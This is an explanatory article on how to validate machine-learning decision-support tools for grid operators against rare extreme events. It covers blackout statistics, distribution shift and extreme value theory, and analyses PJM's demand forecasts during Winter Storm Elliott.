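# Validating AI decision support for rare extreme events in power grids

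## Rare extreme events and the software grid operators rely on

Operators in control rooms staffed around the clock watch the high-voltage electricity network and adjust it as demand, weather and equipment change. Much of what they know about the next hour or day comes from software. A growing share of that software uses machine learning, in which an algorithm learns from past data how to turn inputs, such as temperature and time of day, into a prediction, instead of following rules written by engineers as older programs did. Most of these programs are decision-support tools, which forecast, warn or recommend while a human operator decides. Validating such a tool means gathering evidence that it works well enough for its job. On ordinary days, this evidence accumulates without special effort because every forecast can soon be compared with what happened. Storms and cascading failures provide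 very little evidence, although operators need the most help during these events.

### High-impact, low-frequency events

Engineers and regulators use the term *high-impact, low-frequency event* for a disruption that could severely damage the grid but has happened rarely or never. The reference document is *High-Impact, Low-Frequency Event Risk to the North American Bulk Power System* (2010), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and the U.S. Department of Energy, which followed a workshop in Washington in November 2009. NERC writes and enforces reliability standards for the bulk power system, the network of large power plants and high-voltage lines.

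The 2010 report covered three risks in detail, which POWER Magazine's *NERC Report* described at the time. The first was a coordinated attack, whether physical, digital or both. The second was a pandemic, which could leave too few healthy staff to run power plants. The third included both geomagnetic disturbances, in which solar storms drive stray currents through long transmission lines, and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere.

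Sources disagreed about whether severe weather belonged in this scheme. NERC's summary of the report named large hurricanes among its examples, alongside earthquakes and tsunamis. Two years later, in NERC's *Severe Impact Resilience* (2012), a NERC task force counted hurricanes, tornadoes and ice storms as "normal" emergencies, for which the industry already had procedures. In *Framework for Modeling High-Impact, Low-Frequency Power Grid Events to Support Risk-Informed Decisions*, Veeramany, Unwin and colleagues (2015) at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) listed hurricanes, tornadoes and snowstorms as hazards that could produce high-impact, low-frequency events when they strike "in severe degree". Utilities handle an ice storm of familiar size as routine, but not one that disables a large part of a region's equipment, so it makes more sense to classify events by severity than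 by type of hazard.

Later events pushed the industry in the same direction. In the week of the Texas blackouts of February 2021, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) released a study of supply disruptions. According to pv magazine's *As Texas recovers, report warns grid operators to plan better* (2021), EPRI found that the industry "systematically understates" the probability and depth of many common-mode events, in which a single cause, often weather, disables many resources together. Two years later, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) counted at least seven major heat and cold events since 2011, each of which had led operators to cut off some customers and a few of which had nearly caused the system to collapse. FERC's order *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Weather* (2023) directed NERC to write a standard that makes planners study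 such weather. FERC described this as the first time reliability standards would require it.

### What a control room does

Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment. North American generators turn in step at 60 hertz, and when customers draw more power than the plants deliver, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops far enough, protective equipment disconnects generators to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse. Operators therefore forecast demand, schedule power plants for the next day and adjust their output during the day.

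Operators also have to keep every part of the network within its limits. A line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and voltage that falls too low can collapse across a whole area. US law, as FERC quotes it, defines reliable operation as staying within "thermal, voltage, and stability limits" so that a sudden disturbance does not lead to instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures. In a cascade, one line trips and its power shifts to neighbouring lines, which overload and trip in turn.

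A grid that is within its limits now may exceed them if something breaks in the next minute. Engineers call the loss of a component, such as a line, transformer or generator, a contingency. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must be able to lose any one component and stay within its limits. Control room computers simulate these losses one by one, and if any would cause an overload, the operator changes the flows in advance. N-k is the loss of *k* components together. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses, 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. No control room can simulate them all. Planners study some severe combinations, but Veeramany and colleagues pointed out that the NERC planning standard at the time went no further than the loss of two generating stations across a wide area.

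The N-1 rule protects the grid well against isolated, unrelated equipment failures. In extreme weather, however, the same cold can freeze many plants on the same night while also raising demand for heating. When supply falls short and no other options remain, operators resort to load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. POWER Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* reports that during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, 61,305 megawatts of generation were unavailable and operators shed 23,418 megawatts of load. EUCI's *North American power grid faced extreme weather and cyberattack risks in 2021* reports at least 210 deaths directly or indirectly linked to the outages and a loss to the Texas economy of $80 billion to $130 billion. Poor advice from a decision-support tool on such a night can lead operators to shed too little load, too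 much, or the right amount too late.

### Tools in use and on trial

It is hard to say exactly how widely control rooms use machine learning. NERC's 2024 survey of AI use received only 47 responses and predates the language-model assistant now in service in California. Accounts from individual operators are more current but less complete.

Forecasting demand, wind and solar output is the most established use of AI in power grids. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90 percent of the state's load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasters it had built, one for the charge left in the grid's batteries and one for large customers whose consumption is flexible. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Each averages the results of seven models, and for some extreme weather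 conditions ERCOT adds a forecast from a neural network.

Risk predictors estimate when trouble is likely, so that operators can hold more generation in reserve. MISO, the operator for much of the central United States, uses one. ERCOT listed a similar potential use, a model that would recognise the weather patterns in which its forecasts of net load (demand minus wind and solar output) tend to go wrong.

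Calculating a dispatch that is both low-cost and secure takes so much computing that ERCOT staff have to limit the number of cases they study in real time. A surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of the slow physical simulation, might let them study many more. ISON's *AI in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from an international group of system operators, still listed rapid contingency analysis among potential research areas. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, later reported that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

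Operators also have to deal with too much information. Kroposki (2025) noted in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* that even regular weather can set off a great many alarms. In a serious disturbance, the operator has to find the few that matter. The National Laboratory of the Rockies has built a dashboard to help with this, which runs an AI model on the utility's premises. In *Control Room of the Future*, the laboratory's Seong Choi (2026) lists hurdles to using AI in grid operation, including extreme or edge cases on which the AI has never trained.

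Language-model assistants are the newest of these tools. In 2025 the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) was piloting one for requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, wrote that it would flag anomalies and recommend next steps, while operators kept the final decision. By 2026 it was in production, and Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, wrote that it reviews more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system, and reports times saved but no rate of missed problems. The system also checks planned outages the night before, rather than helping operators during an emergency. For that purpose, PNNL and Amazon Web Services are testing AI systems in a laboratory control room.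 AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* mentions keeping power flowing in a hurricane and planning shutoffs during wildfires as possible uses.

### Hold-out tests and distribution shift

Developers of a learned tool start with historical data, such as several years of hourly demand and temperature. They train the model on most of it, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the record. A flexible enough model can fit that data by memorising it, so they measure its errors on the data they kept out of training. This hold-out test is the standard way to check a machine-learning model.

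A model of grid load can have a low average error without using weather data. Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the regional reliability body Texas RE, built a demonstration model of ERCOT's hourly load from 2023 and 2024. Its mean absolute error, the average size of its misses, was 480 megawatts, well under 1 percent of peak loads of 70,000 to 85,000 megawatts. The model did well without weather inputs because load follows the seasons and its own recent past. Dziho listed the missing weather data among the model's limitations.

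Suppose that a model with this record missed by 10,000 megawatts in every hour of one extreme day. Two years contain 17,544 hours, so the mean error over the whole period would rise from 480 megawatts to about 493. The root mean squared error, another common score, gives large misses more weight. In Dziho's example it was 670 megawatts, and the same day would raise it to about 765. Neither figure would alarm someone who did not know about that day, because an average over ordinary and extreme hours almost entirely reflects the ordinary ones.

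A hold-out test can only examine conditions that the data include, and data from 2023 and 2024 include no hour of February 2021. When the data do include an extreme event such as a storm, developers who shuffle the hours before setting some aside will leave parts of the storm in the training data. In the test, the model then only has to fill in gaps between hours it has already seen. Holding out the whole storm is a harder test and much closer to the situation an operator will face.

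Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. In Texas in February 2021, for example, demand reached 69 gigawatts, while Kroposki gave 57 as the typical winter peak and 67 as the extreme one. How a model fails under such a shift depends on how it works. A random forest, one of the methods in ERCOT's battery and flexible-load forecasters, predicts by averaging the outcomes of similar past cases, so it cannot predict a value higher than the highest in its training data. One trained to forecast demand on winter hours that never passed 60 gigawatts could not forecast 69, however cold it got. A straight-line model can predict values above that range, but only on the assumption that each further degree of cold adds as much demand as the last.

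Rare weather is one source of shift, but changes in the climate and the grid also cause it, even without a storm. At a 2021 FERC conference, panellists agreed that planners can no longer simply project past weather forward. Demand is changing too. NERC (2026) reported that since 2022 it had analysed numerous events in which data centres and other computing loads suddenly disconnected from the grid, and that planning studies had not predicted these losses. A model trained on data from before 2022 would have had little chance to learn that a large block of demand can disappear suddenly.

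A good hold-out score supports only the claim that the tool should perform about as well on days that resemble those in the data. This is strong evidence for a tool that schedules generation on a mild April day, but relying on it during the coldest night in thirty years requires further argument.

### Errors in the tool, its inputs and the response

When operators run short of power after a forecast, the fault can lie in the forecasting tool, its inputs, or the operators' response. Take a cold front that brings far more demand than the operators prepared for. The model may have received correct temperature data but predicted too little demand because its training data included no cold that severe. Or the model may have been sound, but the weather forecast fed into it was five degrees too warm. Or the demand forecast may have been right, but the operators discounted it and called up too few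 plants.

Different causes of failure need different remedies. More training data may improve the model but won't help if an operator has learned to ignore it. One way to separate tool errors from input errors is to rerun the model after the event with the actual temperatures. If the forecast is now correct, the weather data caused the error. Input errors can also last a long time. ERCOT found that bad input data caused most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market, and that some could go undetected for more than six months.

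This kind of diagnosis requires records of what an AI system read, what it did and why. An expert interviewed in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct this information. Without it, a utility could not tell after a near miss whether the model was flawed or a sensor was faulty.

AI decision support still needs evidence behind it when a human stays in charge. At the 2026 panel that Khuhro described, an audience member asked how to test for critical events that a model misses. Part of the answer was that the human provides a second line of defence. That holds only if the operator notices what the tool has missed, under stress and perhaps after months in which it was nearly always right. How well operators do this also needs to be measured.

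Veeramany and colleagues accepted that there were too few extreme events to estimate their probabilities directly. They proposed combining estimates of how often a hazard of a given strength occurs, how likely each piece of equipment is to fail under it, and how the grid then behaves, using expert judgement where data were lacking. People validating a decision-support tool face much the same problem. They can test it on past storms withheld from its training, simulate emergencies, search for combinations of failures that the tool handles badly, prove mathematical limits on its behaviour, or watch operators use it. These methods all substitute for a track record that does not exist, and it is hard to say how strong their evidence must be to justify relying on a tool in conditions it has rarely or never met.

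## What the record of large blackouts can establish

The record of past disturbances is the most direct evidence of how often a grid gets into severe trouble. Utilities in North America have to report large disturbances, and NERC published the reports for many years. The reporting thresholds include an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts of demand for more than 15 minutes and a loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour. Researchers have used this record to estimate how often blackouts of each size occur. The number of emergencies in the record also limits what anyone can learn about a decision-support tool by testing it on real events.

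### Cleaning the data

Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, counted 427 blackouts from 1984 to 1998, an average of one every 12.8 days. About half were related to weather. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, extended the period to 2006 and began with 933 reports. Some were duplicates; six, for example, described the blackout of 14 August 2003. Merging the duplicates left 856 events, and removing voluntary cuts, voltage reductions and events with no recorded size left 547 blackouts.

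Some of the worst errors concern the largest events. NERC's data for 1998 are mostly missing and give no size for that year's great ice storm, so the storm is not in the table of the 15 largest blackouts in *Large Blackouts in North America*, according to the paper's online errata. The same table puts the largest blackout in the western grid at 12,500 megawatts. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, checked the biggest western events, which utilities had originally reported in a hurry, against NERC's annual reports and an expert account, and put the largest at 30,390 megawatts.

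### How fast blackouts become rarer with size

Large blackouts are rarer than small ones, but not by nearly as much as standard reliability models imply. Above some minimum size *m*, the record roughly follows a power law:

P(size > x) = (x / m)^(−α)

If the exponent α is 1, blackouts of twice the size are half as frequent. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. In an exponential distribution, by contrast, each added megawatt cuts the probability by the same percentage, so very large events practically never happen. Western blackouts above 100 megawatts averaged about 1,500 megawatts and occurred about five times a year. The western grid had a blackout of 30,390 megawatts within 22 years, whereas an exponential distribution with the same average would produce one that size about once in 500 million years.

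Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, developed the standard method for fitting the exponent, and the later blackout studies adopted it. The estimates below all use the scale of the formula above. (Some papers quote the exponent of the probability density instead, which is larger by one.)

| Study | Blackouts covered | Size measured by | Events in the tail | α |
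|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carreras and colleagues | Western grid | Power cut off | 102 of 185 | 0.98 ± 0.10 |
| Carreras and colleagues | Eastern grid | Power cut off | 204 of 307 | 0.82 ± 0.06 |
| Hines and colleagues | North America, adjusted for growth | Power cut off | about 120 of 547 | 1.2 ± 0.1 |
| Clauset and colleagues | United States | Customers affected | 59 of 211 | 1.3 ± 0.3 |

Researchers disagree about how well the power law fits. Clauset and colleagues rated the support for it as only "moderate". A log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually falls off faster, fitted the blackouts about as well, and they could not firmly exclude even the exponential. Hines and colleagues had more data and called the support strong, but they compared the power law with a Weibull distribution, a relative of the exponential. At the threshold where the power law fitted best, the Weibull also passed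 the usual test (p = 0.19, where 0.1 or less means rejection). The eastern fit in the table fails that test (p = 0.04), which Carreras and colleagues attribute to having too few large blackouts. *System and sub-system energy resilience during public safety power shutoffs* (2024) finds that both the log-normal and the power law remain plausible in California, where utilities switch off lines to prevent wildfires.

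The power-law and log-normal curves nearly coincide over the range of the data but diverge beyond the largest recorded event, which is the region that matters here. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) calculates how many large events each of five US utilities would need to estimate the average size of such events to within about 10 percent. One utility would need 18,000 events if the tail follows a power law and 800 if it is log-normal. At that utility's rate of 40 large events a year, collecting them would take about 450 years in the first case and 20 in the second.

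When statistical tests cannot separate two distributions, Clauset and colleagues advise looking for a mechanism that favours one of them. Carreras and colleagues proposed one in 2004, in which growing demand pushes the grid towards its limits, blackouts prompt upgrades that pull it back, and the balance keeps it near a point where cascades of any size can occur. Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, objected that the waiting times between blackouts did not fit this account. The 2016 paper replied that waiting times reflect triggers such as lightning, not the state of the grid. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) instead links the sizes of blackouts to the sizes of cities, which also follow a power law. Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*,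 reviewed these explanations and concluded that nobody yet had a full account. The heavy tail is well supported, but there is no agreed theory of how far it extends.

Averages are therefore nearly useless. The 2016 paper estimated that western blackout sizes have a mean of 1,500 megawatts and a standard deviation of about 4,500. A ten-year average lands within 500 megawatts of the true mean only slightly more than half the time. If an operator installed a new warning tool and the average blackout over the next decade was a third smaller, that would be weak evidence that the tool worked. Even with no change in the underlying risk, a ten-year average has a 28 percent chance of falling below 1,000 megawatts.

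### The arithmetic of rarity

A 1-in-50-year event has a 2 percent chance of occurring in any given year. If years are independent, the chance that ten years of data contain no such event is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. For fifty years of data, the chance is still 36 percent. A 95 percent chance of recording at least one such event requires about 148 years of data, far more than most machine-learning tools for the grid are trained on.

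If a tool's true failure rate per severe storm is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* such storms without failing is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one at which this chance drops to 5 percent. For large *n*, that rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A tool must therefore get through about 300 severe storms without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its failure rate is no more than 1 percent. At three such storms a year, that would take a century. A single failure raises the requirement to more than 470 storms. For small samples, the exact formula for the upper limit on the failure rate after n storms without a failure, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is more accurate than the approximation 3/n. A tool with a perfect record in the seven major heat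 and cold events that FERC counted could still have a failure rate as high as 35 percent. After two storms without a failure, the upper limit is 78 percent.

A developer may have excellent reasons to expect the tool's failure rate to be well below 35 percent, but those reasons have to come from evidence other than the seven successes.

### Many readings, few storms

A single storm produces thousands of data points, but they are not independent. Forty weather stations reporting every hour for three days supply 2,880 readings, all of them for the same mass of cold air over the same power plants. If the forecast is too warm at one station at 3 a.m., it is probably too warm at the next station and at 4 a.m. as well.

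Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. For *m* readings whose errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, it is

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 2,880 readings carry about as much information as two independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, they carry about as much as ten, and collecting readings every five minutes would hardly raise that figure. The extra readings help a model learn how this storm developed, but they provide very little information about the next one, which may bring more ice, less wind or different power plant failures.

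Outage researchers deal with this by counting events. Ahmad and Dobson treat outages that overlap in time as one event, and extreme weather can put hundreds of outages into a single event. Anyone who scores a tool on storms should likewise count each storm as one trial. Even separate storms may not be fully independent if they strike in the same winter, when the same plants still lack insulation.

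The grid and the climate change while we wait for more storms, so older records become less representative of current conditions, a problem called distribution shift. Hines and colleagues scaled a 300-megawatt blackout from 1984 to 498 megawatts to match demand in 2000. This adjusts for the amount of demand but not its type, and electric heating makes demand more sensitive to cold. Their data end in 2006, when the grid had little wind and solar power and almost no large batteries. Grid owners always make upgrades after a large blackout, as Carreras and colleagues note, so the grid in service differs somewhat from the one that failed.

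It can be hard to tell even whether large blackouts are becoming more frequent. Hines and colleagues found that the median number of blackouts affecting at least 50,000 customers rose from 11.5 a year before 1998 to 23.5 afterwards, and they suspected that better reporting of smaller events explained much of the increase. A longer record supplies more events, but the older ones are weaker evidence about the present. Each time a developer retrains the tool, part of its track record also comes from an earlier version.

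### Extreme value theory

Engineers who build dams and sea walls have long had to plan for floods larger than any on record. Their main mathematical aid is extreme value theory. A theorem from the 1970s shows that, for a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold follow approximately the same formula, the generalized Pareto distribution. For a threshold *u* and an excess *y* above it,

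P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, the values have an upper limit, as temperatures often seem to. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential, e^(−y/σ). If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and the power law above is the special case with ξ = 1/α and σ = ξu. The mean is finite only if ξ is below 1, and the variance only if ξ is below one half. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, estimated α at 0.73 to 1.47 for the cost of large outages at five utilities, which corresponds to ξ between 0.68 and 1.37. The fitted tails had infinite variance at all five utilities, and an infinite mean at the three where α was below 1.

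The theory gives planners a principled way to go beyond the data. If the threshold is exceeded λ times a year, the level expected to be exceeded once in *T* years is

u + (σ/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1]

Hines and colleagues made an equivalent calculation for North America. Using 5.3 blackouts a year above 1,000 megawatts and an exponent α of 1.2, they estimated the 100-year blackout at 186,000 megawatts, more than three times the largest in their data. They warned that the estimate was very sensitive to α. It rises to 233,000 megawatts if α is 1.15. At the limits of their margin of error for α, it is about 300,000 megawatts (α = 1.1) and about 125,000 megawatts (α = 1.3).

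That range reflects only the uncertainty in one number, and the assumptions can also fail. With a positive ξ, the formula sets no upper limit on the size of a blackout, but a blackout cannot exceed the demand on the grid, which Carreras and colleagues put at roughly 150,000 megawatts for the whole western grid. The threshold is also hard to choose, because a low one lets in ordinary events that follow a different pattern and a high one leaves too few events to fit. The standard method assumes that events are independent, so analysts have to reduce each storm to its peak. It also assumes that the underlying conditions stay the same. Analysts can let σ or λ drift over time to represent a changing climate, but they then have to estimate the drift from the same few extremes.

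An analyst could also fit the formula to a demand forecasting tool's largest errors to estimate how badly it might miss once in 20 years. This works only if past and future errors have the same causes. If the tool's worst misses so far fell on public holidays, a formula fitted to them can't estimate its error on a night when heating demand exceeds anything in the training data.

### Building the estimate from its parts

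The alternative is to estimate the risk piece by piece, as Veeramany and colleagues proposed in their 2015 framework. In *Trial Implementation of the High-Impact, Low-Frequency Power Grid Event Risk Framework*, Veeramany, Coles and colleagues (2016) applied the framework to earthquakes. They laid a standard test grid with 145 buses (connection points) over a map of Washington State. An existing seismic study supplied annual frequencies for 40 earthquakes, at ten epicentres and four magnitudes.

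For each earthquake, a model of ground motion gave the shaking at every site. The team used fragility curves, which relate shaking to the probability that equipment breaks, to determine which components failed. They drew 5,000 random outcomes for each earthquake, 200,000 in all. For each outcome, they checked which customers still had a path to a working generator, and added up repair times of 72 hours for a line, 360 for a bus and 768 for a transformer. They then multiplied the energy that customers would go without in each outcome by the outcome's frequency, and summed the results to get an expected unserved energy of 25 megawatt-hours a year.

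That figure is misleading by itself. The test grid serves 283 gigawatts, so 25 megawatt-hours is about a third of a second of its demand, and nearly all of that energy is lost in very rare disasters. The report gives a frequency of 6 in 100,000 per year for losing about 300 gigawatt-hours or more. That is about once in 16,700 years, not once in 1,600 as the report states. Expected unserved energy is also an average, and Carreras and colleagues advise against using averages for blackouts. PNNL's average is at least finite, because the model contains a limited set of earthquakes and a limited grid, but any error in the frequencies or fragility curves affects it.

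The comparisons within the model are more useful than the total. One epicentre accounted for 96 percent of the risk, and strengthening a single bus would remove 88 percent of it. Veeramany and colleagues had said in 2015 that a risk model's main value is seldom its bottom-line number. A tool's developers could also use a ranking like this to choose which emergencies to test first, but it would need better physics. The trial checked only whether customers were connected to a generator, not whether the surviving lines could carry the power, and it left out aftershocks and the grid's reliance on fuel supplies. The team said its results did not necessarily reflect real losses.

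### Near misses, other regions and physical laws

Smaller events carry information about larger ones, so the arithmetic above is too strict in treating each disaster as a yes-or-no trial and ignoring everything else that engineers know. Ahmad and Dobson could estimate the slope of the tail from about 200 large outage events, which the five utilities accumulated in 1.5 to 5 years. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) points out that if the trend continues, it also describes blackouts larger than any seen so far. The weak point of this extrapolation is the assumption that the trend continues.

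Near misses can also show how failures spread. Suppose that each line outage leads on average to *r* further outages, with *r* below 1. The expected total is the initial number divided by 1 − r. Carreras and colleagues note that a large utility can estimate this spread from one year of ordinary outages, because the spread does not have a heavy tail. With *r* at 0.3, ten initial outages grow to about 14. But if a storm leaves the grid so stressed that *r* rises to 0.8, the same ten grow to 50, and data from calm days would not show that increase. Near misses also differ in where the outages occur. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) examines lines that fail within the same minute. These lines almost always form a connected group, while the slower outages of storms and cascades tend to be scattered across the network. For a forecasting tool,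 the most informative near misses are days when it erred badly and spare generation covered the gap. They test the tool under strain with little harm, but only up to the severity of those days.

Other regions add events that are closer to independent. Hartmann and colleagues list tail exponents for New Zealand, Sweden, Norway and China that correspond to α between 0.6 and 0.8, so heavy tails are not peculiar to North America. The general shape of the distribution is more consistent across regions than the details are. In *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009), the power law describes only 15 percent of events when size is measured by unserved energy, and fewer than 10 percent when it is measured by lost power. Hurricanes dominate the record in the American Southeast but barely appear in the Midwest's. A weather model can be trained on severe storms from other parts of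 the world, but a tool that predicts power plant failures also needs data on how well the local plants withstand the cold.

Because physical laws hold in every storm, the flow calculations behind the N-1 check also apply to combinations of broken lines that have never occurred. Simulation can therefore produce emergencies that are missing from the record. But physical laws do not give the probabilities of these emergencies, and cascades also depend on relay settings, hidden defects and what operators do. Carreras and colleagues argued in 2004 that many of the sequences of events behind large blackouts are ones nobody had anticipated.

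## Demand forecasts in Winter Storms Elliott and Fern

Winter Storm Elliott crossed the central and eastern United States between 21 and 26 December 2022. Operators in the Southeast shed more than 5,400 megawatts of load, the largest deliberate cut on record in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of the continent east of the Rocky Mountains. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, narrowly avoided shedding load. Its day-ahead forecasts of peak demand were about 7 percent too low on both of the worst days. PJM and federal investigators later published accounts detailed enough to trace the forecast from the models to the control room.

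### How PJM made its forecast

PJM starts forecasting a day's demand six days ahead, according to its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). Three weather companies supply hourly forecasts for 28 weather stations, and PJM averages them, giving more weight to the companies that have performed better. It feeds the results into several models, each trained on three years of past data, and combines their outputs in a second weighted average. PJM updates this ensemble forecast every hour as new weather forecasts and actual demand figures arrive.

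Staff then adjust the next day's forecast by hand, using what they know about each model's weaknesses, and agree on the final version with the dispatchers. At least two days before a holiday, they also check how far off the models were on the same holiday in earlier years and correct for any repeated error. The forecasts for past Christmases had usually been too high, and the team had recently improved how it corrected for this.

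On 19 December, before Winter Storm Elliott, PJM's forecasters warned its dispatchers of a blizzard and extreme cold. On 22 December, the two groups raised the peak demand forecast for the next day from 124,600 to 127,000 megawatts, and the forecasters made a preliminary forecast of 124,000 megawatts for the 24th.

On the 23rd, demand at first came in lower than forecast. The team concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would do so on the 24th as well. The day-ahead peak forecast for the 24th ended up at 121,723 megawatts, about 2,300 below the preliminary figure. The low demand on the 23rd may have had another cause, since PJM's gas specialists noted that same morning that the cold front had not yet reached the eastern part of the system, where gas demand was still low to moderate. By evening the cold had spread, and demand peaked at 136,010 megawatts. The forecast for the 23rd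 was 9,042 megawatts, or 6.6 percent, too low.

The energy economist Paul Sotkiewicz later traced how the forecast for a single hour, 8 a.m. on 24 December, changed as it approached. These are the figures that Sotkiewicz (2023), in *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*, gives:

| Forecast made at | Forecast demand (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5:45 a.m., 23 December | 119,745 | −8.62% |
| 9:45 a.m., 23 December | 119,798 | −8.58% |
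| 11:45 a.m., 23 December | 119,837 | −8.55% |
| 5:45 p.m., 23 December | 120,177 | −8.29% |
| 11:45 p.m., 23 December | 126,155 | −3.73% |
| 5:45 a.m., 24 December | 129,244 | −1.37% |

The forecast barely changed for twelve hours, then rose by 6,000 megawatts in the next six hours. High demand on the evening of the 23rd probably caused some of that correction, since the ensemble takes in actual demand every hour. The correction came late for scheduling, because PJM's day-ahead market closes at 11 a.m. and the process that commits extra plants to meet PJM's own demand forecast begins after 4:15 p.m.

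The 8.62 percent error applies to one hour, forecast 26 hours ahead. PJM reports that it forecast a peak of 121,723 megawatts for the day and that the actual peak was 131,113, so the forecast was 7.2 percent too low. Both errors are far above PJM's average error for peak demand that December, which Chen (2023), in *System Operations Report*, puts at 2.20 percent.

### Power plant failures did more of the damage

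PJM expected to have about 155,700 megawatts of generation available on the 24th, which would have exceeded the actual peak by more than 24,000 megawatts despite the poor forecast. But plants failed throughout the storm, and forced outages rose from 13,449 megawatts early on the 23rd to 46,036 by 6 a.m. on the 24th. That increase of about 32,600 megawatts was three and a half times the error in the peak demand forecast.

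PJM had also misjudged supply. It had allowed for some failures, and recent cold spells suggested that 5 to 10 percent of generation might fail, but the rate reached 24 percent. Its scheduling tools rely on what plant owners report about availability and start-up times, and in 92 percent of the outages, owners gave less than an hour's notice or reported the failure afterwards. PJM also expected customers who had agreed to cut their use on request to provide about 7,400 megawatts of relief on the 24th, but it estimates that they provided 2,400.

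FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) concluded that accurate demand forecasts alone could not have overcome the plant failures. Better forecasts would still have given operators reason to call up more plants and arrange imports earlier.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Other grid operators also underestimated demand. FERC and NERC examined 64 forecasts of peak demand on 23 and 24 December, which eight operators made one to four days ahead. Only eight of the forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25 percent for the 23rd and 8.51 percent for the 24th.

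PJM attributed its forecast error to the combination of extreme weather and a holiday. Its training data ran from mid-2019 to mid-2022 and included no cold as severe as Elliott's. The temperature also fell faster than it had in at least ten years. The data covered only three Christmases, none with Christmas Eve on a Saturday, which had last happened in 2016.

Because the training period was short, the models' training data also contained none of the ten highest winter peaks that Sotkiewicz lists for PJM, all of which occurred before mid-2019. Elliott's peak was too low to make that list, so PJM had experienced demand this high before, but the data used to train its models did not include it.

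Sotkiewicz argued that forecasters should have ignored the calendar and looked at past days with similar weather, such as 30 January 2014, when demand peaked at 136,437 megawatts. As a forecast, that figure would have been almost exactly right for 23 December and 4 percent too high for the 24th. A single day chosen with hindsight is weak evidence for a method, but it suggests that older cold spells held useful information. However, older data becomes less representative as rooftop solar panels, data centres and new appliances change how demand responds to temperature, which is one reason PJM retrains its models.

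Electric heating can make demand rise much more steeply in severe cold. Heat pumps draw warmth from outdoor air, and when the air is too cold they depend on electric resistance heaters, which use far more power. FERC and NERC noted that hourly demand in homes with heat pumps can be up to four times as high at −23°C as at 0°C. PJM checked federal statistics and found no significant switch to electric heating that would explain its low forecasts, but that check does not establish how much more power existing heat pumps used at temperatures missing from the training data.

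Errors in the temperature forecasts caused only part of the error in the demand forecasts. Some operators reran their models with the temperatures that actually occurred, a test called a backcast, and the results were still wrong. One likely reason is that the temperature dropped so quickly. Heaters normally switch on and off at different times, but after a sudden drop many run continuously. Strong wind also pushes cold air into buildings, so two days at the same temperature can need very different amounts of heating.

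### Beyond the coldest day in the data

How a model errs in colder weather than its training data covers depends on its mathematical form. In a hypothetical region, demand is 90 gigawatts at 5°C and rises by 2 gigawatts for each degree below that, reaching 110 gigawatts at −5°C, the coldest temperature in the training data. Below −5°C, backup heaters switch on and demand rises by 3 gigawatts per degree, so true demand at −20°C is 110 + 15 × 3, or 155 gigawatts.

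A decision tree sorts the training days into groups using a series of cut-offs, such as "colder than −2.5°C". Its prediction for a new day is the average demand of the training days in the same group. Suppose the coldest group contains three days, at −3, −4 and −5°C, with demand of 106, 108 and 110 gigawatts. The tree predicts 108 gigawatts at both −5°C and −20°C, and the prediction at −20°C is 47 gigawatts too low. Random forests and boosted models, which combine many trees, have the same limit because each tree's prediction is constant beyond its last cut-off.

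Many neural networks are built from units whose output is zero up to some threshold and then rises in a straight line. In this example, a single unit fits the training data perfectly:

demand = 90 + 2 × max(0, 5 − temperature)

At −20°C the formula gives 140 gigawatts. This is closer than the tree's answer but still 15 gigawatts too low, because it extends the slope of milder weather. (Networks built from other kinds of unit can level off instead, much as a tree does.)

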